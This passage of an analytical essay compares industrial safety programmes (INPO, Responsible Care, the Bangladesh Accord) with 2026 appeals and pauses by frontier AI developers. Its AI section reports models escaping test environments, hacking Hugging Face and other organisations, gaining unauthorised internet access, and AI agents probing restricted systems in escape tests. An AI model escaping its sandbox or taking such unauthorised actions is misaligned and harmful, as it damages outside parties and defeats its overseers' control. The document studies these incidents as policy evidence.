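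The public does not see the reports. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, says this confidentiality is one reason INPO works, because staff are more candid with inspectors who won't embarrass them publicly. But GAO found about 12 cases over two years in which the NRC had not issued a public warning about a possible safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry privately. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such warnings anyway.

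Plants have improved a great deal since INPO began. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced at full power, and shut down automatically about six times a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Radiation doses and industrial accident rates had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels. These figures come from INPO itself, and tighter government rules and better equipment must account for some of the improvement. INPO and the NRC failed to prevent a near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid.

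Two features of the nuclear industry make INPO hard to copy. Most utilities had their own regional markets when they founded it, so they risked little by letting another utility's engineers into their plants. Frontier developers would risk much more, which may be why mutual inspection was so unpopular among the experts that Alaga and Schuett cite. Safety was also profitable for utilities. An INPO executive told Camacho (2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*) that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so utilities earn more by avoiding shutdowns. AI developers lack this incentive to delay a training run, because a delay usually reduces their earnings.

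New reactor companies have been less enthusiastic about INPO. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. Some of the others said they might join later, but an adviser to one said it was too early to commit. Companies that did not experience the Three Mile Island accident may see INPO mainly as bureaucracy.

The oil industry considered a similar body after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill. The co-chairman of the presidential commission on the spill told Claims Journal (2010) that it would have to supplement strong federal regulation. In 2011 the industry created the Center for Offshore Safety within its own trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, although the commission had warned that a body so close to an industry lobby would lack credibility.

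### A chemical programme without penalties

The American chemical industry also started a safety programme after a disaster. In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company could do little to protect its own reputation. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade association, adopted the safety programme, called Responsible Care, and made it a condition of membership.

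The programme had ten principles and more than 100 management practices. Companies had to have a plan to reduce waste, for example, but each decided by how much. They graded their own progress and sent the results to the association. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any company for poor performance.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this made members cleaner. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which American factories must report the toxic chemicals they release. Their sample covered 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. The programme had 130 members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and members owned about a third of the facilities. The other companies were the comparison group.

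King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. Because comparing total emissions would have made large companies look bad, they then estimated how much a facility of a given size would normally emit in its branch of the industry that year. A facility's score was the difference between this estimate and its actual emissions, and a company's score was the average of its facilities' scores, weighted by facility size.

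Members polluted more than non-members of similar size in the same branches of the industry, and their scores improved more slowly. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half during the period. After the programme began, non-members cut their emissions faster than before, while members continued at roughly their earlier rate.

King and Lenox are cautious about claiming that the programme made members worse. Their second analysis removed all fixed differences between companies, such as an unusually dirty product, so it could estimate the programme's effect only from the few companies that joined or left after 1990. It found no significant effect in either direction. Members might also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more honestly. The study's firmest conclusion is that members showed no sign of reducing pollution faster than other companies.

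Later research partly supports this conclusion. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger compared similar plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership in the programme raised toxic pollution by about 16%. But in a companion study, they found that membership reduced the likelihood of accidents by roughly two-thirds. If both results are right, the programme reduced the danger that had prompted its creation. An explosion would have damaged every member's reputation, whereas few people outside the industry would have noticed somewhat higher emissions at one plant.

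### Why weak performers join

King and Lenox found that large, well-known companies tended to join Responsible Care, a voluntary programme, as one would expect of companies with valuable reputations. Companies that polluted more than others in their branch of the industry also tended to join, although a voluntary programme should appeal most to companies that already behave well, since they have the least to change.

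A company with a bad record has more to gain from looking respectable, and if campaigners or regulators accuse it of carelessness, it can point to the code it has adopted. When outsiders can't see who follows the code, good and bad members look the same. The code can therefore attract the companies least likely to follow it, which economists call adverse selection. Members may also make less effort after joining because nobody is checking, which is called moral hazard. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds free riding, in which some companies leave others to do the work of improving the industry's reputation.

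Suppose membership costs 1 in dues, and the respectability it brings is worth 6 to a dirty company and 2 to a clean one. Following the code would cost the dirty company another 7 but the clean company only 0.5, because the clean company has already done most of what the code requires.

| What happens to the company | Dirty company | Clean company |
|---|---|---|
| Joins, and nobody checks | +5 | +1 |
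| Joins, and inspectors make it comply | −2 | +0.5 |
| Stays out | 0 | 0 |

Without inspections, both companies join, and the dirty one gains more. With inspections, the dirty company stays out, so the label becomes accurate but that company keeps polluting as before. It will join and clean up only if staying outside costs it more than 2. Customers could impose that cost by refusing to buy from it, or an insurer could by raising its premiums.

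The industry eventually tightened Responsible Care. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative answered the study by citing a new management system and a security programme that outsiders would verify. Basta, writing in the trade press, accepted that Responsible Care might have begun as an attempt to avoid regulation, but praised its later move to compulsory auditing.

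### Binding contracts after Rana Plaza

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them workers in its clothing factories. Within weeks many of the brands that bought clothes from Bangladesh signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety, a five-year contract with trade unions. About 200 brands and retailers from more than 20 countries eventually joined, according to Covington (2018), the law firm that represented the unions. Together they bought from more than 1,600 suppliers.

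Unions had been asking for such a contract for years. An earlier version was a conditional commitment that would take effect once four large brands had signed. By the end of 2012 only the American company PVH and the German retailer Tchibo had signed, even though a factory fire that November had killed more than 100 workers. Much of what the unions wanted was already in writing before Rana Plaza, so the disaster seems to have made brands willing to accept an existing plan.

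The Accord employed independent inspectors, who published their findings and set deadlines for repairs. Brands had to hold their suppliers to the deadlines, help make the repairs affordable and stop buying from factories that refused to make them. A factory that ignored the inspectors could therefore lose many of its largest customers at once.

A brand that broke its promises faced binding arbitration. The unions would first complain to a steering committee with equal numbers of union and brand representatives and a chair from the International Labour Organization, a UN agency. The committee had 21 days to decide. Either side could then take the dispute to arbitrators. If a brand refused to pay, the unions could ask a court in its home country to enforce the ruling under the New York Convention, a treaty under which most countries recognise foreign arbitration awards.

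The global union federations IndustriALL and UNI used this procedure twice, bringing cases against two fashion brands in 2016, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *PCA Press Release* (2018). The court, an intergovernmental organisation in The Hague, administered the cases, while the unions and the brands chose the arbitrators. The unions argued that the brands had neither made suppliers carry out repairs on time nor agreed to terms that would let the suppliers pay for the work. The arbitrators confirmed that the Accord's commitments were binding, as the law firm Freshfields notes in *Update on Bangladesh Accord and landmark arbitration rulings*. Both brands settled before a final ruling.

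One brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund for workers, according to IndustriALL. The repair money averages at most about $13,000 per factory, which would not pay for much structural work. The brands also avoided most of the bad publicity because their names stayed secret. Even so, other signatories learned that the unions were willing to bring a case and that arbitrators would hear it.

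When the first Accord ended in 2018, it reported that factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards that inspectors had found. But binding arbitration may not have been essential to this progress. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies had refused to sign the Accord because they feared legal liability. They set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which gave unions no comparable power to enforce its promises. In 2018 the Alliance reported that its factories had completed about 93% of their repairs. The figures are hard to compare because each programme reported its own results and the two shared many factories. But both had inspectors and could cut off factories that refused to make repairs, and that may have mattered more than the brands' own exposure to arbitration.

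### Which conditions made the difference?

| Case | Trigger | Parties | Outside body | Monitoring | Penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium research, 1939–40 | Fear of a German bomb | A few laboratories | None in 1939, a scientific committee in 1940 | Journal editors from 1940 | Delayed publication | Failed in 1939, worked in the US from June 1940 |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Fear of dangerous bacteria | Laboratories in many countries | US National Academy of Sciences | None at first | None at first, later loss of funding | Seven-month pause, followed by rules |
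| Vaccine pledge, 2020 | Fear of a rushed approval | 9 companies | The FDA | FDA review of trial data | No approval | Kept, but the FDA required much the same |
| INPO, since 1979 | Three Mile Island | 22 companies in 2025 | INPO, backed by the NRC | Inspections about every two years | Peer pressure, dearer insurance, suspension | Large improvements in safety and output |
| Responsible Care, 1989–96 | Bhopal and public distrust | 130 to 160 companies in the study | Trade association | Self-assessment | Expulsion, never used | No sign of faster cuts in pollution |
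| Bangladesh Accord, 2013–18 | Rana Plaza | About 200 brands and their unions | Independent inspectors and arbitrators | Published factory inspections | Arbitration for brands, lost orders for factories | Most known hazards fixed |

Six cases can't establish which conditions matter. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and six cases cover at most six of them. Several conditions also tend to appear together, since an industry that accepts inspectors is more likely to accept penalties too.

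Famous cases also make successful agreements look more common than they are. Agreements that collapse before anyone signs leave few records, and hardly anybody would remember the brands' unfinished 2012 agreement if Rana Plaza had not collapsed. Researchers may also conclude that a threat was credible simply because the companies complied. They could partly avoid these problems by listing every industry that suffered a disaster in some period and checking how many later adopted shared limits.

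The cases are mainly useful for ruling out simple rules. Having few parties was not enough in 1939, when an agreement failed although only two groups were doing the crucial experiment. It was also not necessary, since about 200 brands signed the Accord. That agreement could work with so many members because the unions could enforce the contract against each brand separately, so one brand's failure to comply gave the others little reason to leave.

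A shared disaster seems more likely to start a safety programme than to make it work. The nuclear, chemical and clothing programmes all followed disasters, but members of the chemical programme, Responsible Care, did not reduce their pollution any faster than other companies. A disaster isn't always necessary, since the biologists paused before anyone had been hurt. According to the researcher Jennifer Nash, trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considers untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. Public distrust could therefore start a programme where there has been no single catastrophe.

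The programmes differ more clearly in inspection and penalties. INPO and the Accord had both and achieved a good deal, while Responsible Care had neither in practice and achieved much less, at least on pollution. The DNA pause is the main exception, since it succeeded without either. But it lasted only a few months and meant only a delay for most biologists, so it is weak evidence that competing companies would keep a long and expensive promise without anyone checking.

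### How a threat of regulation can sustain self-regulation

Most of these groups also faced the prospect of government regulation. King argues in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes use the threat of regulation or pressure from campaigners to discipline their members, and usually have outsiders check compliance. But the chemical industry feared regulation too, and that didn't make Responsible Care effective at reducing pollution. Whether such a threat works may depend on whom it would hurt.

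A vague threat to regulate a whole industry does little to solve the prisoner's dilemma its companies face over self-regulation, unless there are very few of them or regulation would be extremely costly. Suppose regulation would cost each of n companies 10, proper self-regulation would cost each 3, and the government regulates them all if standards are generally poor. Each company that cheats might then raise the chance of regulation by 1/n, so complying saves a company 10/n on average and costs it 3. In an industry of three companies, each would save about 3.3 and so would comply. With five companies, each would save only 2, so all five would cheat and end up paying 10.

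The result changes if a single violation by any company would lead to regulation of them all. A company that expects all its rivals to comply can then accept a loss of 3 to avoid a loss of 10, however many rivals it has. It faces an assurance problem, which inspections can help solve. But the government has to notice the violation and be willing to act on it.

When a regulator can punish violators individually, companies don't need to trust one another. If it catches half of all violators, a fine of more than 6 makes cheating unprofitable, even if every other company cheats. The NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", could close one badly run plant and leave the rest open, and the FDA could refuse one company's vaccine. King and Lenox note that INPO had twice revealed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

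A larger study also suggests that the threat of regulation matters. In 2000, John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett found that toxic emissions had fallen faster in American states where more people belonged to environmental groups, which presumably made new regulation more likely. But those states also differ in other ways, so the threat may not explain the whole difference.

Companies must also believe that good behaviour will prevent regulation. Voluntary restraint can't do that if a strict law is certain to pass, and it isn't needed if no law ever will. American AI developers may be closer to the second situation at the federal level, because President Trump opposes binding rules. The Accord is the main exception among the lasting programmes. The Bangladeshi government had enforced its building laws poorly, and unions with an enforceable contract took over part of a regulator's job.

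Camacho reports that the NRC plans fewer inspections of nuclear power plants, which its chair justifies partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. The change may soon provide a further test of whether INPO's members behave well partly because they fear the NRC. If they do, weaker government oversight could also make INPO less effective.

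## Have appeals and public pressure made AI developers slow down?

Since March 2023, scientists, campaigners and eventually the developers' own employees have publicly appealed for slower or more controllable AI progress. For more than three years, as far as is known, no frontier developer stopped training a model in response. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into other companies' computers, and within weeks both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some of their training. The order of events suggests that incidents did more than appeals to bring about the pauses, though appeals may have influenced how the companies reacted.

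### What the appeals asked for

The last column shows what happened next, which the appeal did not necessarily cause.

| Appeal | Who made it | Message | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, March 2023 | More than 30,000 people, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk | All laboratories should stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | No laboratory announced a pause |
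| Hunger strikes, September 2025 | Three activists | Anthropic should stop racing, and Google DeepMind should promise to halt if its rivals did | Neither company announced a change |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | Tens of thousands of people, including the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and Prince Harry | Governments should ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be safe and the public supports it | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released new flagship models within five weeks |
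| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | 1,171 employees of frontier developers | The US government should support an international effort to develop tools for slowing progress | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
| Jacob Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | One Anthropic researcher | AI developers are gambling with people's lives | Four heads of AI companies endorsed a slower pace days later |

The 2023 letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies. It asked for a public, verifiable six-month pause by all the key developers, and said governments should impose one if the companies did not act quickly. In April, Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI may have spent much of the six months doing roughly what the letter asked, but for its own reasons. Google said in May that it was training Gemini,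 a competitor to GPT-4. Musk, who had signed the letter, founded his own AI company that year.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Two months after the letter, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) did suggest that developers could agree to limit how much frontier capabilities grew each year, but no such agreement followed.

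Anthropic had just ended a delay about as long as the one the letter requested. In an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei said the company held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the new technology was. It released the model in March 2023, shortly before the letter appeared. The company delayed release, not training, but this shows that a developer can hold back for months without a public campaign.

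In 2025 some campaigners turned to more disruptive protests. Police arrested members of the group Stop AI for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco office. In September one activist fasted outside Anthropic's office for several weeks, and two others fasted outside Google DeepMind's in London. The London protesters wanted Hassabis to say publicly that his company would halt development if every other major developer did, which would have been close to a conditional commitment.

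Hassabis did not agree to it. Four months later, when an interviewer asked him about a joint pause, he said "I think so." That answer did not bind his company to anything, and there is no sign that the hunger strike prompted it.

The Future of Life Institute also organised the October 2025 statement, which was easier for developers to ignore. It opposed superintelligence, which no company claimed to have built, and did not specify which training run would go too far. A company could release a more capable model every few months without clearly going against it.

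The employees' letter of July 2026 asked the US government for tools for slowing AI development rather than for an actual slowdown, which made it easy for employers to support. Headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief (2026) show that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. OpenAI had just joined most major technology companies in a letter urging the government to protect open-source AI. That protection could make the pace of progress harder to control, because a developer can't take back a model that anyone can download.

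Even so, the letter may have made the companies more aware of one another's views on coordination. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that it helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary, meaning that everyone knows this and knows that the others do too. In an assurance problem, that could make each developer more confident that its rivals would hold back. The signatures of leading scientists at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are some evidence of such common knowledge, but little evidence of what the companies' boards would accept. Schulman also wanted developers to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

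Coxon had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards a self-improving superintelligence, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). His warning quickly became a political issue. Berkowitz reported that by the weekend of 12 September, members of Congress were begging House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session to deal with AI.

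### The pauses of 2026

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in the July incident, models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. Most of the pauses that followed affected reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model is rewarded for doing tasks well. Models often use computers and software tools at this stage, so weak security can let them reach systems outside the company.

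| Developer and date | Stated cause | Length | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | The Hugging Face incident, and signs that its Astra model might be dangerous in cyberattacks | Two weeks | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Smaller training runs and tests |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | The same, plus new security requirements for the run | Longer than two weeks | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and tests |
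| Anthropic, summer | Its own models' unauthorised actions | Several weeks | Some training of unreleased models | Other training |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | Security work, including tests by AI agents |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Unauthorised behaviour by GPT-6.1 Astra | Release shelved, with GPT-6.2 following in November | Public release of that version | Work on later versions |
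| Anthropic, November to January | A higher standard of safety and security | At least six weeks | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports two reasons for OpenAI's summer pause. One was the Hugging Face attack, in which Astra took no part. The other was early evidence that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack skills. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of such skills.

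OpenAI said the summer measures "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" while it secured its training systems and monitored more of what its models did. According to its *Path to Astra*, the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs when it restarted its largest run on 28 August.

Anthropic's summer pause followed a similar discovery. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says that the company reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported in early September that Anthropic had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. The company's own announcement described a narrower pause, covering only the training environments it considered riskier.

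In September one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to get onto the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that, before restarting training, the company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

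OpenAI published its account of the restart three weeks later, on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Until then, a rival relying on public statements could easily have thought the pause was still going on. If the pause had been part of an agreement, the three-week delay in detecting the restart would have been about twice as long as the pause.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns, according to KTVU. The company said it had to weigh the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. It released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later. The decision made customers wait a little longer for an upgrade but did not clearly slow the development of later models.

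Anthropic's delay is the only one in the table that wasn't prompted by an incident or a dangerous test result. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. UA.News adds that Amodei intends to extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on security by January. But he announced the delay on the last day of the month when training was due to start, so part of the delay had already passed.

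### What the pauses cost

None of the companies has published a figure for the cost, but Greg Brockman said OpenAI had paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security drive after the July incident, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are usually six to 12 months behind. Six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over a Chinese one. Both figures overstate the loss, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued.

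*Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate* describes a future scenario in which Anthropic stops work on a dangerous model and loses perhaps $2 billion of its market value a day. Over six weeks, the loss would be $84 billion, slightly more than the $81.3 billion the company raised on the stock market in November. But this figure is a guess about an emergency, and investors would probably react less to a planned delay that left the company's existing products on sale.

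Developers would also have had to do some of the work even if they had no wish to slow down. A company whose models break into other people's computers has to secure its systems, if only to avoid lawsuits and losing customers. The incident-driven pauses resemble an airline grounding its planes to fix a fault, which loses the airline money but doesn't commit it to flying less.

No developer made its pause conditional on a rival's, so none of the pauses was coordinated restraint. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training over the summer, but each was responding to its own models' behaviour, and neither is known to have relied on the other's restraint.

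### From 12 September to 30 November

The three executives who endorsed Amodei's September essay committed to little. Hassabis said the details still needed "working through". Altman went further on one point, promising independent evaluators the same access to OpenAI that Amodei had promised them at Anthropic. He also said OpenAI didn't need to wait for new laws or an exemption from competition law before acting on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

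The companies kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after the essay, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. In mid-November, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba all released new flagships within ten days of one another. A Washington Post report had already raised the question of what the calls to slow down meant in practice if OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

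These releases make the companies look worse than they should. Pacing does not forbid new models, and a company may have largely finished a model before its chief executive promised anything. The rate of improvement would be a fairer test, but 11 weeks is too short to measure it. Even if the best models normally gain 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, they would gain only about three points in that time, and halving the pace would lower that gain by about one and a half points. The index could not reliably detect a change that small, since its estimate for Claude Fable 5.1 moved by two points within weeks of the model's release.

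On 30 November, Amodei and then Altman and Brockman published longer proposals within hours of each other. Amodei still considered stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman wrote that "we need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people".

The two companies still disagreed about whether the law should set the pace, but they moved closer to agreeing on how to measure progress. OpenAI offered to publish its perplexity scores regularly, and Amodei welcomed this as a step towards a common measure of capability, Diario TI reported. But OpenAI's chief scientist admitted that the scores are hard to compare between companies. The essay did not specify where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.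 Eleven weeks after the four endorsements, no two of these companies had announced an agreement to slow down.

### What would show that an appeal made the difference?

A pause that follows an appeal is weak evidence that the appeal worked if the developer had another good reason to pause. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that appeals influence developers. If they do, a developer might have a 90% chance of pausing after a serious incident. If they don't, the chance might still be 80%, because the incident is reason enough. A pause after an incident should then raise this person's estimate only from 50% to about 53%.

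A delay is stronger evidence that appeals influence a developer when no incident prompted it. Suppose that, without an incident, a developer has a 30% chance of delaying if appeals influence it and a 10% chance if they don't. Someone who was 50% confident that appeals influence the developer should become 75% confident after seeing it delay. The percentages are invented, but they show why Anthropic's November delay is stronger evidence of the effect of appeals than the summer pauses. It would be weaker evidence if something else, such as the company's own plans, made such a delay likely.

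Better evidence could come from inside the companies. Board minutes, for example, might show that a delay was on the agenda because of the employees' letter. Testimony from people who were there would also help, especially if they had no reason to favor either the campaigners or the company. Chief executives' public explanations are less reliable, because any chief executive would rather appear to have acted responsibly than to have given in to pressure.

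The terms of a pause can also indicate whether an appeal caused it. The 2023 letter asked for a joint, verifiable pause in training above a stated level of capability. If two developers announced such a pause soon after a new appeal, with the same threshold and dates, the appeal would be a likely cause. The developers that paused in 2026 did so separately, and in most cases their terms followed from security problems. None adopted the terms of any of the five appeals.

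Another approach would be to compare a company that campaigners targeted with a similar one they left alone. If the two behaved differently afterwards, that would be some evidence that the pressure worked, although campaigners might have chosen the company they thought most likely to give way. The hunger strikes came close to such a test, since they targeted Anthropic and Google DeepMind but not OpenAI. Neither targeted company announced a change, so the comparison showed no difference.

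### Which pressures mattered most?

The evidence is clearest that incidents made developers slow down. OpenAI linked its summer and September pauses to particular incidents, and stopped the most work while it repaired the weaknesses that had allowed them. Anthropic's summer pause also followed its own discoveries. The Hugging Face incident affected people outside OpenAI too. Amodei gave it as one of two reasons he changed his mind about speed, and wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to them.

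But incidents don't always lead to pauses. Google also disclosed that its model had broken into three companies during security tests. The break-ins happened in May, and Google reported them in September only after the Wall Street Journal asked, according to KTVU. Google does not appear to have announced a pause in training. Anthropic's models had broken into the same number of organisations, so severity probably doesn't explain the difference. Anthropic's leaders may have been more willing to pause. It may also have mattered that Anthropic discovered its incidents while the Hugging Face attack was still in the news, whereas Google's had happened months before the public knew of them.

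A company's own tests have helped slow development at least once, independently of outside pressure. OpenAI slowed Astra partly because of what the model might be able to do, although Astra had not attacked anyone. But such tests depend on thresholds the company chose earlier, and outside critics may have influenced those choices.

Employees can put more pressure on a developer than most campaigners can, because the company needs them. The best example is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved after its own researchers objected. Amodei says that recruits can also influence the companies they turn down. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell those companies why, and he says the companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is a plausible account of how one company's restraint can spread, but Amodei has the most reason to believe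 it, and he offers no figures. This kind of pressure may also work better for evaluators or published research than for a slower pace, because many talented researchers want to work at the company that is ahead.

Coxon's resignation probably influenced when the executives spoke. ABC News notes that their agreement followed his warning. Within days of the warning, Congress was discussing emergency action and Senator Sanders was pushing to outlaw the most advanced AI. Berkowitz thinks that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. If so, the resignation worked mainly by making regulation seem more likely, much as disasters did in the nuclear and chemical industries. But it cannot have caused the summer pauses, which came earlier.

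David Sacks suspected the September appeal might be an "election-season psyop", a manipulation timed for the congressional elections of 3 November. Anthropic's delay counts against this, because Amodei announced it almost four weeks after the elections. The delay also partly meets Sacks's challenge to slow down without waiting for the government. It does not refute his charge of regulatory capture, because a company could make a modest sacrifice to gain influence over a law that would affect it for decades.

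The stock market seems to have affected the timing more than the decisions. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Anthropic went public on 19 November, in the largest stock-market listing in history, and announced its delay 11 days later. It may have waited until after the listing partly because a company about to sell shares has an obvious reason to avoid bad news about its next product. But a listing gives a company no obvious reason to delay a training run, and once its shares are trading, its executives must answer to more owners if it falls behind.

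### A favourable reading and a sceptical one

A supporter of appeals could argue that the appeals prepared the response before the incidents made it urgent. The unions had a draft agreement ready when Rana Plaza collapsed. Similarly, the employees' letter had named the goal of "pacing the frontier" and made it respectable inside the companies by September. Amodei signed the letter, used its phrase as the title of his essay and linked to the letter in the text. Without the letter, he and his rivals might have treated the Hugging Face attack purely as a security failure, repaired their systems and said nothing about speed.

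On this reading, appeals have a cumulative effect that is easy to miss. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic declined to sign a letter asking for a six-month pause. Three years later both said publicly that the industry should slow down, and Anthropic delayed a major training run though no incident had forced it to. No single letter would have achieved that, but years of argument may have made it easier for executives to change course when the danger became more obvious.

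A sceptic would reply that changes in the models are enough to explain why the executives changed their minds. Both of Amodei's reasons were about what the models had begun to do. He does not credit the 2023 letter, which he still thinks was premature, and he may have signed the employees' letter because he already agreed with it. Anthropic had also held back a model before anyone asked it to, so another delay need not be a response to outsiders.

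Sceptics can also point out that the companies gave up little. The longest pause in training so far is about six weeks, and in every case the developer chose when to resume. Critics had another reason for suspicion in October, when someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok replied that companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas the argument about AI is public.

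The sceptical reading better explains the pauses from July to September, because their causes, timing and terms all match security problems. But it doesn't explain as well as the favourable reading why the heads of three other developers endorsed a slower pace for the whole industry. An incident at one developer would not by itself lead them to do that, and after the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation they were expected to take a position. Anthropic's November delay fits either reading, since it could be a response to years of pressure or the choice of a company whose founders have long been more cautious than most.

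Campaigners could make their influence easier to judge by asking one developer to postpone a particular training run by a stated number of weeks, when no recent incident had given it a reason to delay. If the developer agreed and similar companies carried on as before, the appeal would be the most likely explanation. A refusal would also be useful, because the company would have to say publicly what it would need from its rivals before agreeing.

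## Do AI developers keep safety promises that become costly?

A voluntary commitment has no legal force, but breaking one can still harm the company. Researchers may quit or turn down job offers, customers may stop trusting the company with their data, investors may wonder what else it has misrepresented, and regulators may conclude that the industry needs binding rules.

Suppose a developer, Alder, has promised to delay a training run, and would lose 4 units of value through damage to its reputation if outsiders noticed it breaking the promise. If they have a 50% chance of noticing, Alder's expected loss from breaking the promise is 2, so it keeps the promise only if it would lose less than that by delaying. A clearer promise that raised the chance to 90% would raise this limit to 3.6. But if Alder would lose 10 by delaying, it will break even a perfectly clear promise, because the damage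 to its reputation is at most 4.

A safety promise can also become harder to keep after a company makes it. A company that promises to stop at a dangerous level of capability gives up almost nothing while its models are far below that level. By the time they approach it, rivals are probably close behind, and stopping could mean losing the lead. A company can therefore keep its promise for years without showing whether it would do so under pressure.

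Customers and investors may punish a company for poor security but hardly mind if it breaks a promise to slow down. Customers have good reason to care whether a model leaks their data, but most would like the next model sooner. Investors want to avoid scandals, but they have also paid for rapid growth.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's strategy relies heavily on reputation. Amodei calls it a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market-like forces push its rivals to copy it. His main example is recruiting. People who join Anthropic tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them there, and he says those companies become more interested in the practice "almost without fail", presumably to avoid losing more candidates. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Because each rival copies the practice out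 of self-interest, nobody has to negotiate an agreement.

Other developers published safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one in 2023, and OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators on the day Amodei announced it. But adopting either practice is a much smaller sacrifice than postponing a major training run, and governments were also asking for safety frameworks by 2024.

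Mowshowitz worries that recruits may not be giving their real reasons for choosing an employer. Someone who wants a job at Anthropic has to fit its culture, so they may praise a safety practice that had little to do with their decision. The company they turned down then overestimates how much recruits care about the practice. Mowshowitz thinks the results are usually good anyway, but companies that adopt a practice because of this false impression might drop it once they learn what recruits want.

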